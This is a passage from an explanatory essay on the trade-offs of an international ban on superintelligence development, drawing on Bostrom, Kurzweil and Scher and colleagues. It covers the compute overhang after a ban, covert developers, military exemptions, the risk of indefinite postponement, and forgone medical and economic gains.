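If a ban lasted ten years and the computing power that a dollar buys kept growing 1.49× a year, the budget that paid for Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then buy 54 times as much, or 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If algorithms also improved 3× a year, they would multiply effective compute by another 59,000. Better algorithms would therefore contribute far more to the increase than cheaper chips, and a ban that covered only training would do little to stop algorithms from improving.

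A broader ban would reduce the jump. Scher and colleagues' draft restricts research as well as training, and chipmakers would have less reason to invest if their customers couldn't train larger models. Governments could also lift the ban gradually. A cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP and rose fivefold each year would take more than six years to reach 2.7 × 10²⁸. This would work only if the countries still trusted one another enough to maintain the cap.

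Without a ban, training compute growing 5× a year would increase almost ten-million-fold in the same decade, if developers could find the money and power. So a ban would still cause a delay, but the accumulated chips would make the last stage of development faster. That matters most if people need experience with weaker systems to make stronger ones safe. Bostrom's extreme case is worse, because chips could become so good during a long ban that someone could run a superintelligence on consumer hardware, which would make the ban unenforceable.

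### Less careful developers and stronger states

Kurzweil's objection that a ban leaves the work to less responsible people is most convincing when only one country has a ban. Under a global ban, a secret developer would have far fewer chips and experts than today's companies, which would slow the project and give investigators more time to find it. But its leaders would be willing to break the law, and their safety work would probably get little outside review.

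An exemption for national security could cause a similar problem, but with a government's approval. Bostrom warns that it would move AI work from companies to the military, which would reduce public oversight, put more emphasis on destructive uses and raise the risk that someone would use AI to seize power. An international ban without exemptions could avoid much of this, but its inspectors and police would need wide powers, which he fears could lead to a global totalitarian system. Scher and colleagues reply that racing to build superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, though both claims are guesses about institutions that don't yet exist.

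Bostrom also sees a permanent ban as a danger. Officials might postpone superintelligence each time the agreed date arrived, just as a swimmer hesitating at cold water can keep deciding to go in a minute later, especially if they were neither old nor ill and had little to lose by waiting. He thinks this is more likely when one international body controls the timing, because no competitor can force a decision. The American and Chinese vetoes in the draft treaty would add to this danger.

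### Lost medical and economic gains

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. This is an upper limit on the deaths that a year's delay could cause, because even a successful superintelligence would not prevent every death immediately. Bostrom expects the medical benefits of AI just below human level to arrive slowly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach people worldwide. A superintelligence might shorten this process, but nobody knows by how much.

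The draft treaty allows existing models and specialised medical AI, so a ban would not stop all medical progress. The loss would be whatever a superintelligence could achieve beyond what those systems can. If specialised AI or ordinary medicine slowed ageing, waiting would become much less harmful. In Bostrom's example, if the rate of age-related decline fell by 90%, a 50-year delay might carry no more risk of death than a delay of less than 10 years does now.

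The economic cost depends on which countries stop. A country that stops alone is likely to lose business to its competitors, and Kurzweil's warning about economic suicide fits this case best. Under a global ban, no country gains that advantage, but all of them give up some growth. Scher and colleagues also expect losses for industry and financial markets. Bostrom adds that a recession could make people more pessimistic and more inclined to fight over limited resources, which would make an international ban harder to maintain.
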